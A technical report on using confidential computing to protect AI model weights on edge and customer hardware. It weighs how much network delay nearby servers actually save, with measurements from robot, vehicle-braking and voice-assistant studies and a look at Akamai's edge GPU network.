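# Confidential computing for edge AI: cutting network delay while protecting model weights on third-party hardware

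## Why a model would run on someone else's nearby machine, and what confidential computing promises

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for running software on a computer whose administrator cannot read what the software is processing. AI companies are interested in it because it could protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying its owner or following the owner's restrictions on its use. A company with secret weights would therefore rather keep the model on its own machines, but customers often want it elsewhere, partly to reduce delay.

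Inference, or running a trained model to produce an answer, usually happens on a server that the user reaches over a network. The user's wait includes the round-trip time, which a message takes to reach the server and return, excluding the server's own work. It also includes the time to first token, measured from when the request reaches the server to when the model produces the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. Moving the server closer shortens only the round trip. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip takes at least 20 milliseconds to a server 2,000 kilometres away and half a millisecond to one 50 kilometres away. Real cables take detours and pass through switching equipment, which increases both times.

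### Four places to run a model

The network delay disappears if the model runs on the user's own device, such as a phone, laptop or robot. Memory and power then limit the model's size, though less than they used to. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* (Delgado, 2026) describes small desktop NVIDIA machines that users can link in groups of up to eight to run large models such as Muse Spark Open. Developers of open models like this one publish the weights, so theft is not a concern. A developer with secret weights faces a much greater risk of theft, because the customer owns the device, keeps it for years and can take it apart.

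A server on the customer's premises, in a hospital basement or a factory, has more room for a large model and is still only metres of cable away. Customers often have a reason other than delay for running a model there. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* gives a legal one: privacy rules keep sensitive records in the building, so the model has to run there too. NVIDIA's sales page *Confidential AI Solutions* gives two examples. Deepgram, which makes speech models, uses confidential computing to protect its weights on the premises of regulated customers, and SpaceXAI does so on Dell servers.

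An edge provider rents out computing at many sites close to users. One site can serve a whole city, so customers share the cost of the hardware and network round trips stay short. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a whitepaper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, gives lower network latency and real-time applications as the reasons for a model owner to use an edge provider.

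The last place is a distant cloud region, a group of large data centres that may serve half a continent. It has the most hardware and the longest round trip. Many model owners rent their servers, so they often have to trust a third party even in the cloud. At the edge, more people can physically reach the machines, because edge sites and customers' server rooms are numerous and unevenly guarded, while a cloud company guards a modest number of very large buildings.

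### Who could take what

Three parties take part in inference on outside hardware. The model owner is the company that trained the model and wants to keep its weights secret. The platform operator owns or operates the machine that runs the model. The customer sends questions and documents and receives answers.

| Party | Brings | Could take | Could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights, and usually the software that runs them | The customer's prompts and answers | The weights |
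| Platform operator | Machine, network connection, building | Weights, prompts and answers | Control of its machine to hostile software |
| Customer | Prompts and private documents | Weights, if it also runs the machine | The privacy of its data |

The risk to the operator gets less attention than the other two. NVIDIA points out that a tenant's software may contain malicious code or break out into the rest of the machine. Confidential computing adds to this concern because it prevents the operator from inspecting the software.

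When a model runs on the customer's premises, the customer is also the platform operator. It has an administrator's password and a key to the server room, and it has the most obvious use for a free copy of the model. At an edge site the customer normally has neither the password nor the key, but it can still send the model many questions and try to reconstruct or imitate it from the answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include defences against extraction from a deployed model among the owner's requirements. Hiding memory does not provide these defences, because the answers are meant to leave the machine.

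### Why ordinary encryption leaves the weights exposed

Companies have long encrypted data at rest, on disks, and in transit, across networks, but neither method protects data in use. Suppose a model owner sends an encrypted file of weights to an edge site. To run the model, the server has to decrypt the file into its main memory and copy the weights to a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic. For every token, the GPU multiplies tables of weights by lists of numbers that represent the text so far. In the simplest case, one layer computes *y = Wx*, where *W* holds the weights and *x* the incoming numbers. If the GPU used the encrypted values for *W*, *y* would be meaningless.

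Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would avoid this. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, and they treat full decryption as a requirement.

The weights stay readable in memory for as long as the model is serving users. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists those with access to them on an ordinary server: the host operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), another tenant with enough privileges, or a person standing at the machine. Stealing the weights need not take long, since a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each makes a 70-gigabyte file, which fits on a pocket drive.

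### The sealed part of the machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to stop the rest of the machine, including its administrator, from reading or altering the TEE's memory. Confidential computing means processing data inside a TEE, so that data is protected in use as well as in storage and in transit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three properties of a TEE: even the operating system's kernel cannot access its memory, outsiders cannot use debugging tools to pause the program or trace its steps, and the hardware can produce a signed proof of what is running inside.

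Early TEEs held a single program or part of one. Servers now mostly run a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, called a confidential virtual machine, so developers don't have to rewrite their software to fit. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the memory is protected. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, and an encryption engine on the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. An administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext, and the host software never holds the key.

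This protection stops at the main processor, but the weights also have to reach the GPU. A GPU setting called confidential mode extends the confidential virtual machine's protection to the GPU. When the GPU starts in this mode, it and the driver inside the virtual machine establish shared secret keys. Data for the GPU is then stored in encrypted form in ordinary memory that anyone on the machine can read. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, where hardware firewalls block access from the rest of the machine.

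The weights are unencrypted inside the protected region. On NVIDIA's H100, the GPU that Gu and colleagues studied, code and data must be in plain text in the GPU's memory during computation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither this memory nor the direct links between GPUs, and that the next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both. How much this gap matters depends on who is trying to steal the weights. The H100's memory is in the same package as its processor, and Gu and colleagues treat attacks that open the package as outside the protection's scope, noting that such attacks have a high chance of destroying the chip.

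All this encrypting and copying takes time. Confidential overhead is the extra time or lost throughput caused by turning on confidential mode, with everything else unchanged.

### Attestation, and where trust ends

A model owner a thousand kilometres away cannot see whether a server really has a TEE or only pretends to. Attestation is the remedy: a signed statement from the hardware saying which chip, firmware and software are running. At launch the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the operator cannot reach, and the owner compares the result with the fingerprint of the program it approved. If they match, the owner can hand over the key that decrypts the weights, a step known as key release. Until then the operator's disk holds only a scrambled file. (A patient thief might keep that file in the hope that someone later breaks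 the cipher, a risk that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list.)

The signature is only useful if the signing key is genuine, which the chain of trust is meant to establish. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this chain as a series of checks in which each layer of software depends on the one beneath it, down to a root that the user simply has to trust. In an NVIDIA GPU, the root is in the hardware. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses on the chip during manufacture, and the GPU signs its attestation reports with another key derived from identities embedded in the silicon. The GPU also refuses to start firmware that NVIDIA has not signed.

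RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses "attestation" more loosely, to include assurances about a model's fairness, robustness or performance. A hardware attestation covers none of these. It only identifies the program, so a program that wrote the weights to an open disk would still pass the check if the owner had approved it.

The chain of trust starts with the chip maker. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, argue that nothing in the design stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from together producing valid attestations for a fake TEE. They add that this would not necessarily give them access to a TEE that is already running, but a fake that passes attestation would still receive the key to the model owner's weights. Outsiders also have difficulty checking for mistakes. Most of NVIDIA's security components are closed and barely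 documented, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the design by intercepting messages between its parts.

Allen and colleagues explain that TEEs guard mainly against hostile software, and that the designs now common in servers gave up some resistance to physical attack to protect far more memory. The TEE.fail attack exploits this trade-off, so protecting the model still depends partly on whoever secures the building. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry's standards group, aims to make reading a TEE no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". That aim, which is about the cost of an attack, is more reassuring for a speech model than for the weights of a leading laboratory's best system, for which a state might spend a great deal.

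### The main technologies

Intel's SGX, which first appeared in personal computers in 2015 and remains in server chips, seals off a single program or part of one. Intel's newer TDX seals a whole virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP does the same on AMD server processors and also protects the contents of memory against tampering. Arm's TrustZone, common in phones and small devices, divides a processor into a normal half and a secure half that typically protects keys and fingerprints. Arm's CCA, announced in 2021, brings sealed virtual machines to newer Arm processors. NVIDIA's confidential mode arrived with the H100 and continues in the later Blackwell and Rubin chips. It usually depends on a main processor with TDX or SEV, though NVIDIA now also offers a "bare-metal" version in which the model owner controls a whole dedicated server at someone else's site.

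Nearly all of this equipment is for servers. Small devices usually start with TrustZone, whose secure half was not designed for large models. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a more limited use for such hardware, which is to tie licensed weights to one device so that they cannot be moved to another.

### Hiding the customer's data and hiding the owner's weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two aspects of confidential computing that sellers often group together as protecting "models and data." The confidential data aspect, as they call it, is hiding prompts and answers, and the confidential model aspect is hiding the weights and the model's architecture. A system may do either or both, and each needs its own design.

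Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too heavy for an iPhone, belongs to the first kind. Apple is extending it to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud, and NVIDIA describes a promise to the user that nobody, including the people who built the system, can look at the conversation. That user has no reason to care whether Apple's weights are safe. A bank that runs a licensed model in its own server room is in the opposite situation. It already holds its own data, and the model owner wants to keep the weights secret from the bank.

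The two aims also differ in who verifies the attestation. The customer, or software acting for the customer, verifies it before sending a prompt to protect data, while the model owner verifies it before releasing the key to protect weights. A system can provide one protection without the other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the customer's encrypted connection ends at the operator's ordinary server, which passes the prompt into the TEE. The weights stay sealed, but the operator can read every prompt. Conversely, a system running an open model can keep conversations private but has no secret weights to protect.

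When a system is meant to protect both model weights and prompts, each party has reason to distrust a TEE program that another party built alone. The model owner could have added a hidden channel that leaks prompts, and the operator could have added one that leaks weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to audit the source code, rebuild the program, and confirm that it matches the one in use.

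For a model owner considering the edge, the most important point is that a thief gains more by stealing weights than by stealing prompts. Someone who breaks into one edge site can read the prompts that pass through it, which harms those customers but doesn't expose anyone else's data. The weights are the same at every site, so a single theft gives away the whole model permanently, and each added site is another place where that could happen. Unprotected copies elsewhere could also be stolen, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, asks for equivalent protection during fine-tuning and other training after a model is first built.

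### What has to be measured

Whether a protected model on a nearby machine is worth having depends first on whether the shorter distance saves more time than the protection adds, which varies with the job. Suppose, for illustration, that the shorter distance saves 20 milliseconds per round trip and confidential computing adds 3 percent to processing time. If a full answer takes five seconds to generate, the protection adds 150 milliseconds, so the user waits 130 milliseconds longer overall. A robot that sends many short requests, each taking the server 100 milliseconds, saves 20 milliseconds on each and loses only three to the protection. That leaves the question of who can still take the weights when every protection is switched on and working as designed.

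## A humanoid robot served from an edge node and from the cloud: how much delay location saves

In *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (January 2026), Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi of the University of Leeds connected a humanoid robot to a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text. They ran the model on an edge node, a server placed with the mobile network's radio equipment, and also used it through a cloud service. The robot got its answers about 5 percent sooner from the edge node than from the cloud.

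The robot, a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, streamed video from its camera, and people asked it questions about the scene aloud or through an app. The model was Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 11 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, it would need 22 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of the edge node's GPU, an NVIDIA L4, so the researchers stored each weight in four bits. They also capped answers at 50 tokens. For the cloud comparison, they sent the same prompts to a copy of the model that NVIDIA hosts.

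They timed each request from when the camera captured a frame to when the complete answer arrived. On 200 questions collected with the robot in a laboratory, the edge node took 1,600 milliseconds and the cloud service took 1,685. The edge node was also slightly more accurate. Text generation took more than 85 percent of the edge node's time, or over 1,360 milliseconds. Everything else, including the network, took less than 240 milliseconds.

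Switching to a smaller model saved about nine times as much time as moving from the cloud to the edge. On the same L4, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, an open model with two billion weights, answered at least 750 milliseconds faster than the larger model on the edge node, and in less than half the cloud service's time. It was also less accurate. It scored 77 percent on the robot's own questions and 28 percent on Robo2VLM, a public benchmark about robots handling objects, where the larger model scored 41 percent. It kept up with the larger model at detecting people and following instructions but did worse on spatial relations and on moving politely among people.

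### Why the 5 percent does not isolate distance

The two copies of Llama differed in more than location. The edge copy ran in compressed form on an L4, a modest GPU, behind the researchers' own web service. NVIDIA ran the cloud copy with its own serving software, on hardware that Ahmad and colleagues do not identify. If that hardware generated text faster than the L4, the edge server saved more than 85 milliseconds on the network, but slower generation offset part of the saving. If requests had to wait at a busy cloud service, the network saving was less than 85 milliseconds. The researchers did not report round-trip time separately, so their results do not show which happened.

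A test in Singapore comes closer to an answer. In *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud*, Yet, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recorded two and a half minutes of video from a G1's camera and replayed it, sending one image every half second to a model that had to reply with a movement command (forward, left, right or stop). They used the same serving software at an edge node on their own 5G network and in an Amazon data centre in Mumbai. Mumbai was the nearest Amazon region that offered servers with NVIDIA's H100 GPU at the time, as the Singapore region had none.

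| Model (Qwen2.5-VL) | Round trip, edge / cloud | Total delay, edge / cloud | Saved at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, 4-bit | 20 / 84 ms | 391 / 529 ms | 138 ms |
| 7 billion weights, 4-bit | 20 / 84 ms | 402 / 513 ms | 111 ms |
| 3 billion weights, 16-bit | 20 / 84 ms | 490 / 559 ms | 69 ms |
| 7 billion weights, 16-bit | 21 / 84 ms | 608 / 640 ms | 32 ms |

The network paths barely changed from row to row, so the fall from 138 milliseconds to 32 must come from differences between the machines. The edge node gave each model only a slice of a GPU, while Mumbai had a whole H100. With the heaviest model, the edge node took 446 milliseconds to finish its answer after the first bytes reached the client, and Mumbai took 317. With the lightest model, the two took almost the same time for this part, and the edge node's whole advantage came before the first bytes arrived. That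 advantage was more than twice the difference in round-trip time. A likely reason is that uploading an image takes more than one trip across the network, though Yet and colleagues did not test this.

Whether 138 milliseconds matters depends on how soon the reply is needed. With the lightest model, 98 percent of replies from the edge node arrived within half a second, compared with 18 percent from Mumbai. Both delivered every reply within one second. The researchers also ran the three-billion-weight models on a Jetson Orin NX, a small NVIDIA computer of the kind robots carry, where each reply took around five seconds.

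### Where the time goes

*PhyAI* (2026), which presents software for running robot models on nearby and cloud machines, gives the delay between sensing and acting as a sum:

*total delay = observation + transfer + queue + inference + actuation*

Observation includes reading the sensors and preparing the model's input. Transfer carries the input to the machine that runs the model and brings the result back. The queue is the wait for a free processor. Actuation sends the commands to the robot's motor controller. A nearer server shortens only the transfer. It may lengthen the queue if the site has few GPUs, and confidential mode may lengthen inference.

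In Leeds, inference took so long that the transfer hardly mattered. As inference gets faster, the transfer time stays the same and becomes a larger share of the total. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), a paper by NVIDIA researchers, models the performance of π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA) with 2.7 billion weights that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It estimates that inference takes 3.2 milliseconds on a B100, a powerful data-centre GPU. Over a wired connection to a cloud region 10 milliseconds away in each direction, the estimated total is 23.4 milliseconds, 86 percent of it network delay. The total is 27.8 milliseconds over a 5G link to a nearby server and 273.4 milliseconds over a 4G link to a distant region, with network delay making up almost all of the latter.

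When they scaled the model up to 81 billion weights, the B100 needed about 104 milliseconds per inference, and the network's share on the same wired connection would fall to roughly 16 percent. One round trip from Singapore to Mumbai also made up 16 percent of the lightest model's total. The calculations assume that software uses the hardware's full capacity. A carefully tuned version of π0 on a consumer GPU reached 73 to 83 percent of the predicted speed, so real inference takes somewhat longer and the network's share is somewhat lower.

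Faster chips therefore strengthen the case for nearby servers, but small robot models gain far more from a short network path than large models do, because inference takes up most of the user's wait with a large model. The models that would cost their owners most if stolen tend to be large.

### Round-trip times to edge sites and cloud regions

*Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual argument for edge inference, that requests to the cloud cross a wide-area network with longer and less predictable delay. Measurements support the claim of longer delay, but the saving from using the edge is usually tens of milliseconds. *Latency Components in 5G for Edge Application Discovery and Proximity Services* (2026) gives averages from an earlier study for the part of a 5G connection beyond the radio link: 10 milliseconds to an edge server, 31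 to a local zone (a small cloud site in a large city) and 36 to a full cloud region. Moving from the region to the edge saved 26 milliseconds in that case and 64 in Singapore.

Other comparisons make the edge look much better because they use ratios. *PM-Dedup* (2025) draws on delay measurements from 8,456 users to 6,341 edge servers and 69 cloud locations. For three quarters of the users, the average delay to the cloud was more than 8.5 times the delay to the edge. But that average includes many cloud locations that a company would have no reason to choose for that user. When the comparison used each user's shortest cloud delay instead, only a little over half of the users had a ratio above 1.5.

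Edge networks give users in different places more similar delays. *New Kids* (2026), a comparison of services that run small programs on demand, found that delay closely tracked distance on platforms that served everyone from one region. Across the middle half of test locations, delay varied by only 3 milliseconds on Cloudflare's edge network and 8 on Fastly's. A third edge platform with fewer sites behaved more like the single-region platforms, so the benefit depends on having a site near almost everyone.

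Moving the server closer does not fix a poor local connection. *Evaluating 5G-connected IoT for Power Line Temperature Prediction* (2026) measured delays from Norway to several cloud regions over a commercial 4G and 5G network for 24 hours. The slowest 1 percent of round trips took about 660 milliseconds or more, whichever region the server was in. Congestion or weak coverage in the mobile network is a more likely cause than signal propagation, which is the study's explanation. Light in fibre is far too fast to account for the delays, and they were similar for regions at different distances. A robot on the same network would be affected wherever the model ran.

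Companies can also pay for a better network connection to a distant site. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that used models in the cloud over a dedicated link carrying 30 gigabits per second. Camera images and robot states reached the model within 20 milliseconds about 95 percent of the time, and within 50 milliseconds more than 99 percent of the time.

### When a distant fast server wins

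A server farther away can still answer first if it computes faster. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2025), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, state the condition for a vehicle that can run a model on board or in the cloud. The cloud gives the shorter delay when

*network delay to the cloud < inference time on board − inference time in the cloud*

When the choice is between an edge site and a cloud region, the left side becomes the difference between their round-trip times, and the right side becomes the inference time saved by the faster cloud server. Any time that confidential mode adds at the edge favours the cloud.

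Measurements show that a remote GPU can easily meet the condition. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5, a successor to π0, on several machines. It took 144 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's strongest computer for robots, and 60 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU released in 2020. An A100 with a round-trip time below 84 milliseconds would respond sooner than the Thor. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports up to three times less delay with a strong GPU on the factory's own server than with a Thor on the robot, even including the delay from the Wi-Fi link.

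Sharma and colleagues add waiting time to their condition by replacing *t* with *t* / (1 − *Ft*), where *t* is the inference time in seconds and *F* is the number of frames arriving per second. This is the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals and random processing times. For their own experiment, with 10 frames per second and 95 milliseconds of inference on board, the formula gives a delay of 1.9 seconds. That is far too long, because a camera at that rate sends a frame every 100 milliseconds and a computer that takes a steady 95 milliseconds finishes each one before the next arrives, so the plain subtraction is the better guide here.

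The researchers tested the idea by simulating emergency braking. A car, a truck and a motorcycle approached a stationary obstacle at 20, 40 and 60 miles per hour. A Jetson AGX Orin represented the on-board computer and ran a medium-sized object detector in 95 milliseconds. A server with a workstation GPU represented the cloud and ran a larger, more accurate version in 29 milliseconds, so the cloud returns a result sooner whenever the network delay is below 66 milliseconds. The researchers added network delays they had measured by sending images over Wi-Fi and 5G to an Amazon local zone in Los Angeles.

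With the median delay of 22 milliseconds, the cloud version braked earlier and stopped farther from the obstacle. At 40 or 60 miles per hour, the on-board version often stopped close to the obstacle or inside the zone the researchers had marked as unsafe. With delays of 55 to 65 milliseconds, which were rare in the measurements, the two versions braked at about the same point, as expected from the subtraction, and a fast truck relying on the cloud stopped in the unsafe zone. With the slowest 1 percent of delays, trucks relying on the cloud became unsafe even at 40 miles per hour. When other jobs shared the cloud GPU, the cloud version failed at 60 miles per hour, while the on-board version failed at both 40 and 60.

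At the median delay, most of the cloud's benefit came from its larger model, which the on-board computer could not run fast enough. The cloud's detector detected the obstacle almost 20 metres sooner. Its total delay was only 44 milliseconds shorter, which accounts for just 1.2 of those metres at 60 miles per hour.

The "cloud" server in this experiment was also nearby, in a local zone in the user's own city. This report counts that as an edge site, so the braking results are better evidence for a strong nearby server than for a distant one. The general condition still holds for distant servers, as the Singapore figures show. With the heaviest model, the edge node gained 161 milliseconds before the first bytes arrived, and Mumbai's faster GPU recovered 129 of them, leaving the edge node 32 milliseconds ahead.

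### What a braking vehicle can afford

Sharma and colleagues also calculate how much delay a vehicle can tolerate. If it detects an obstacle at distance *s* while travelling at speed *v*, and can brake with deceleration *a*, its reaction budget is

*reaction budget = s / v − v / (2a)*

The first term is the time the vehicle would take to reach the obstacle without braking. The second accounts for its braking distance. Network delay and inference time together must fit within the remaining time.

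A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) would reach an obstacle 40 metres ahead in 2 seconds. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.25 seconds at full speed. It therefore has 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it travels one metre during each 50 milliseconds of delay. With the savings measured in the 5G study and in Singapore, using an edge site instead of a cloud region would let the car start braking between 0.5 and 1.3 metres earlier.

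At 25 metres per second, with everything else the same, the budget shrinks to less than 40 milliseconds. In the braking experiment, the cloud version needed 51 milliseconds at the median network delay and the on-board version needed 95, so the vehicle would hit the obstacle with either. Saving a few tens of milliseconds on average matters only in the few situations where the vehicle can barely stop in time, while a connection that occasionally stalls for half a second is dangerous in many more. Waymo and Tesla run their driving models on board, which avoids that risk.

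### Once per turn in a conversation

A voice assistant usually incurs the round-trip delay once each time the user stops talking. People expect a quick reply. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) lists average gaps between speakers from one study of ten languages, ranging from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 468 in Danish. The study looked at answers to yes-or-no questions, and the average over all ten languages was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Preparing even one word takes a speaker more than 600 milliseconds, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, so people must plan their reply while the other person is still talking.

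Most voice assistants start later, and they perform several steps in sequence. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support conversations, allows 150 to 300 milliseconds for detecting the end of speech and transcribing it, about 500 for the language model to begin its answer, and 100 to 200 for producing the first sound. The total is 0.75 to 1 second. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which evaluates voice agents, counts an ordinary reply as late only after 2.75 seconds.

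*Latency Is a Sum, Not a Number* (Minessale, 2026) reports tests by SignalWire, the voice technology company that Anthony Minessale runs. One assistant took 1.46 seconds per turn when it waited for a full second of silence before replying. With a wait of 250 milliseconds, the average fell to 1.10 seconds, though the company had also changed one other setting. Saving 26 to 64 milliseconds with a nearer server would cut that 1.10 seconds by 2 to 6 percent. Carrying sound to the assistant and back over an ordinary phone call also takes 120 to 200 milliseconds, much of it in the telephone network's equipment.

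Location matters more when several companies share the work. Speech recognition, the language model and speech synthesis often run on different companies' servers, and Minessale counts six network boundaries in a typical system. Putting all the parts in one place, which can be a cloud region, removes several network trips per conversational turn.

A long streamed answer incurs the network delay once, rather than once per token, because the tokens follow one another through the network. The user waits for the first token to arrive, then receives the rest at roughly the speed the server produces them. Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware*, found that a server GPU lost much of its speed advantage over a Jetson when they added 30 or 60 milliseconds to every token. These delays were hypothetical, and a good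 connection would not add that much to each token.

### Every cycle in a control loop

A robot that sends each new observation to a remote model and waits for a command must wait a full network round trip every time. At 10 commands per second, each cycle lasts 100 milliseconds. The 84-millisecond round trip to Mumbai would leave 16 milliseconds for everything else, while the 20-millisecond round trip to the Singapore edge node would leave 80.

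Extra delay on this scale can spoil a robot's movements. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot arm that worked smoothly at 10 commands per second with about 40 milliseconds between sensing and acting. Slowing inference from 5 milliseconds to 60 made the arm jittery, and it performed much worse. The added 55 milliseconds is close to the difference between the edge and cloud round trips in Singapore.

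Many robot models avoid a network delay before every movement by planning several movements in each inference. The robot carries out one batch, called an action chunk, while the server prepares the next. Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) ran its main model in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot. A chunk took about 250 milliseconds to arrive, but the robot could still issue 50 commands per second. Chunking doesn't remove the delay in reacting to changes that happen after the camera captures an image.

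Pohland and colleagues tested how much delay such a system tolerates. Two robot arms had to pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box. They succeeded in 80 percent of attempts with either the A100 or the Jetson Thor, but in only 30 percent with an older Jetson, which needed 440 milliseconds per inference and often ran out of planned movements. With a desktop machine as the edge server, the success rate fell from 80 to 70 percent when the researchers added a variable network delay averaging 10 milliseconds in each direction. Switching to an A100 brought it back to 80 percent.

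They conclude that a few tens of milliseconds of delay can noticeably reduce accuracy, but this result is weak evidence for that. They ran each on-board test 20 times, and if they did the same here, the drop amounts to two more failures. Switching from the A100 to the Thor had added 84 milliseconds without reducing accuracy. The extra failures may have been due to variation in the network delay or to chance.

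*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tolerates far longer delays by dividing the work differently. A model with seven billion weights runs in the cloud and a small one runs on the robot. The cloud model uses a camera image to work out what the task requires, though that image may be out of date by the time the result reaches the robot. The small model combines the latest result with what the camera sees now and chooses the next movements without waiting for the network. The researchers trained the cloud model on both current and outdated images, with the same correct movement as the target in each case, which pushed it towards information that stays valid for a while.

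In a test with 10 attempts per condition, the divided system controlled a real arm that picked up and placed objects. With 400 milliseconds added to the round trip, it succeeded nine times out of ten whether the scene was static or changing. A rival method, which predicts where the robot will be when the command arrives, succeeded six times in the static scene and three in the changing one. With one second added, the divided system succeeded eight times in the static scene and seven in the changing one, while the rival method failed every time. The samples are small, but simulations with many more attempts gave a similar ranking.

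*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends a similar division, in which task planning can run remotely while motor control and safety checks stay on the robot. In Peng and colleagues' design, the robot carries a standard image encoder and a small trained component, and the seven billion weights stay in the cloud. An owner whose robots can work like this could keep and protect the large model in its own data centre, and would have little reason to put it on an edge provider's machines.

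## Akamai's edge network: many small sites, few GPUs

Akamai, an American company founded in 1998, built its business on keeping copies of websites and videos on servers near the people who view them. It now has more than 4,000 network sites and markets them as places to run AI models close to users. Its GPUs for large models are in only about 20 cities.

In October 2025 Akamai launched Akamai Inference Cloud, which rents out servers with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU. Fierce Network's *Akamai gears up for edge AI with new inference cloud* reports that 17 cities had the new GPUs at launch, compared with 4,300 network sites in more than 700 cities. Akamai's own launch summary gives 20 initial GPU locations. Akamai's chief executive, Tom Leighton, told Fierce Network that demand would decide where the next GPUs went and that all 700 cities were possible in theory.

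In March 2026 Akamai announced that it had bought thousands of Blackwell GPUs. The number of cities with these GPUs has barely changed, so the new ones may have gone into cities that already had some. As of late November 2026, Akamai's list of GPU rental plans, *GPU Linodes*, names 20 cities with the RTX PRO 6000, or about one in 35 of Akamai's cities, and still describes availability as limited. Atlanta has only an older GPU. The other sites can direct traffic, enforce policies and do light processing before or after the model runs.

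The 20 cities are all in North America, Europe and Asia. A user in São Paulo is about 6,600 kilometres from the nearest one, Miami, so the round trip takes at least 66 milliseconds. That is slightly more than the difference between the edge and cloud round trips in the Singapore robot test.

Each RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes of memory, and a customer can rent up to eight in one virtual machine, for a total of 768 gigabytes. For larger models, Akamai has added clusters of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Each eight-GPU server in these clusters has 2.3 terabytes of memory, according to *Akamai launches AI inference & agent sandbox tools* (Lagonsin, 2026).

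### Akamai's claims about speed and cost

Akamai advertises delays up to 2.5 times lower and savings of up to 86 percent. StorageNewsletter's *Akamai to Deploy Thousands of Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026), an edited version of the March press release, describes the baseline only as "traditional hyperscaler infrastructure", meaning the largest cloud companies' systems. It doesn't specify the cloud company, model, city or level of demand, so outsiders cannot check either figure.

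Akamai's third claim, based on test results, is that an RTX PRO 6000 produced 1.63 times as many tokens per second as an H100 when each handled 100 requests at once. The model was a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron with 49 billion weights. The RTX card ran in Akamai's Los Angeles data centre with 4-bit weights, while the H100 ran in an NVIDIA test environment with 8-bit weights. When Akamai tested the RTX card in NVIDIA's environment, again with 4-bit weights, it produced 1,849 tokens per second, about the same as the H100's 1,863. Most of the advertised advantage therefore comes from comparing two different environments. Equal speed would still suit a small site, since Akamai describes the RTX card as far cheaper to buy and power than data-centre GPUs.

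### Open models, and what a closed one would need

Customers can rent a GPU machine and install their own software, or let Akamai run the model. Akamai launched the second option, Akamai Inference, in October 2026 with 12 models that have between 8 billion and 2.8 trillion weights. They include NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4. All 12 are open-weight models, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing their weights from an edge site.

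At four bits per weight, the largest model takes up 1.4 terabytes, nearly twice the memory of the biggest RTX machine. It needs a Blackwell Ultra server or several smaller machines working together, so it probably runs in fewer places than the small models.

Akamai also accepts customers' custom and fine-tuned models, whose owners may well want to keep the weights secret. On the managed service, Akamai's software loads and runs the model, so it must have the weights in readable form. Akamai promises not to keep prompts or responses, but that promise doesn't cover the weights. A customer that rents a whole virtual machine controls the software inside it, but Akamai still controls the host underneath. Akamai's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU Onboarding (limited availability)* describes an option to encrypt the disk, which protects the weights only until the machine loads them. The company's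 other security products, which filter requests and restrict traffic between servers, can help against outside attackers but do not stop Akamai's own administrators from reading a machine's memory.

To keep a closed model secret from Akamai, its owner would need a confidential virtual machine with the GPU in confidential mode, and attestation of both the CPU and the GPU. The owner would also have to keep the decryption key outside Akamai's control and write or audit the program that runs the model.

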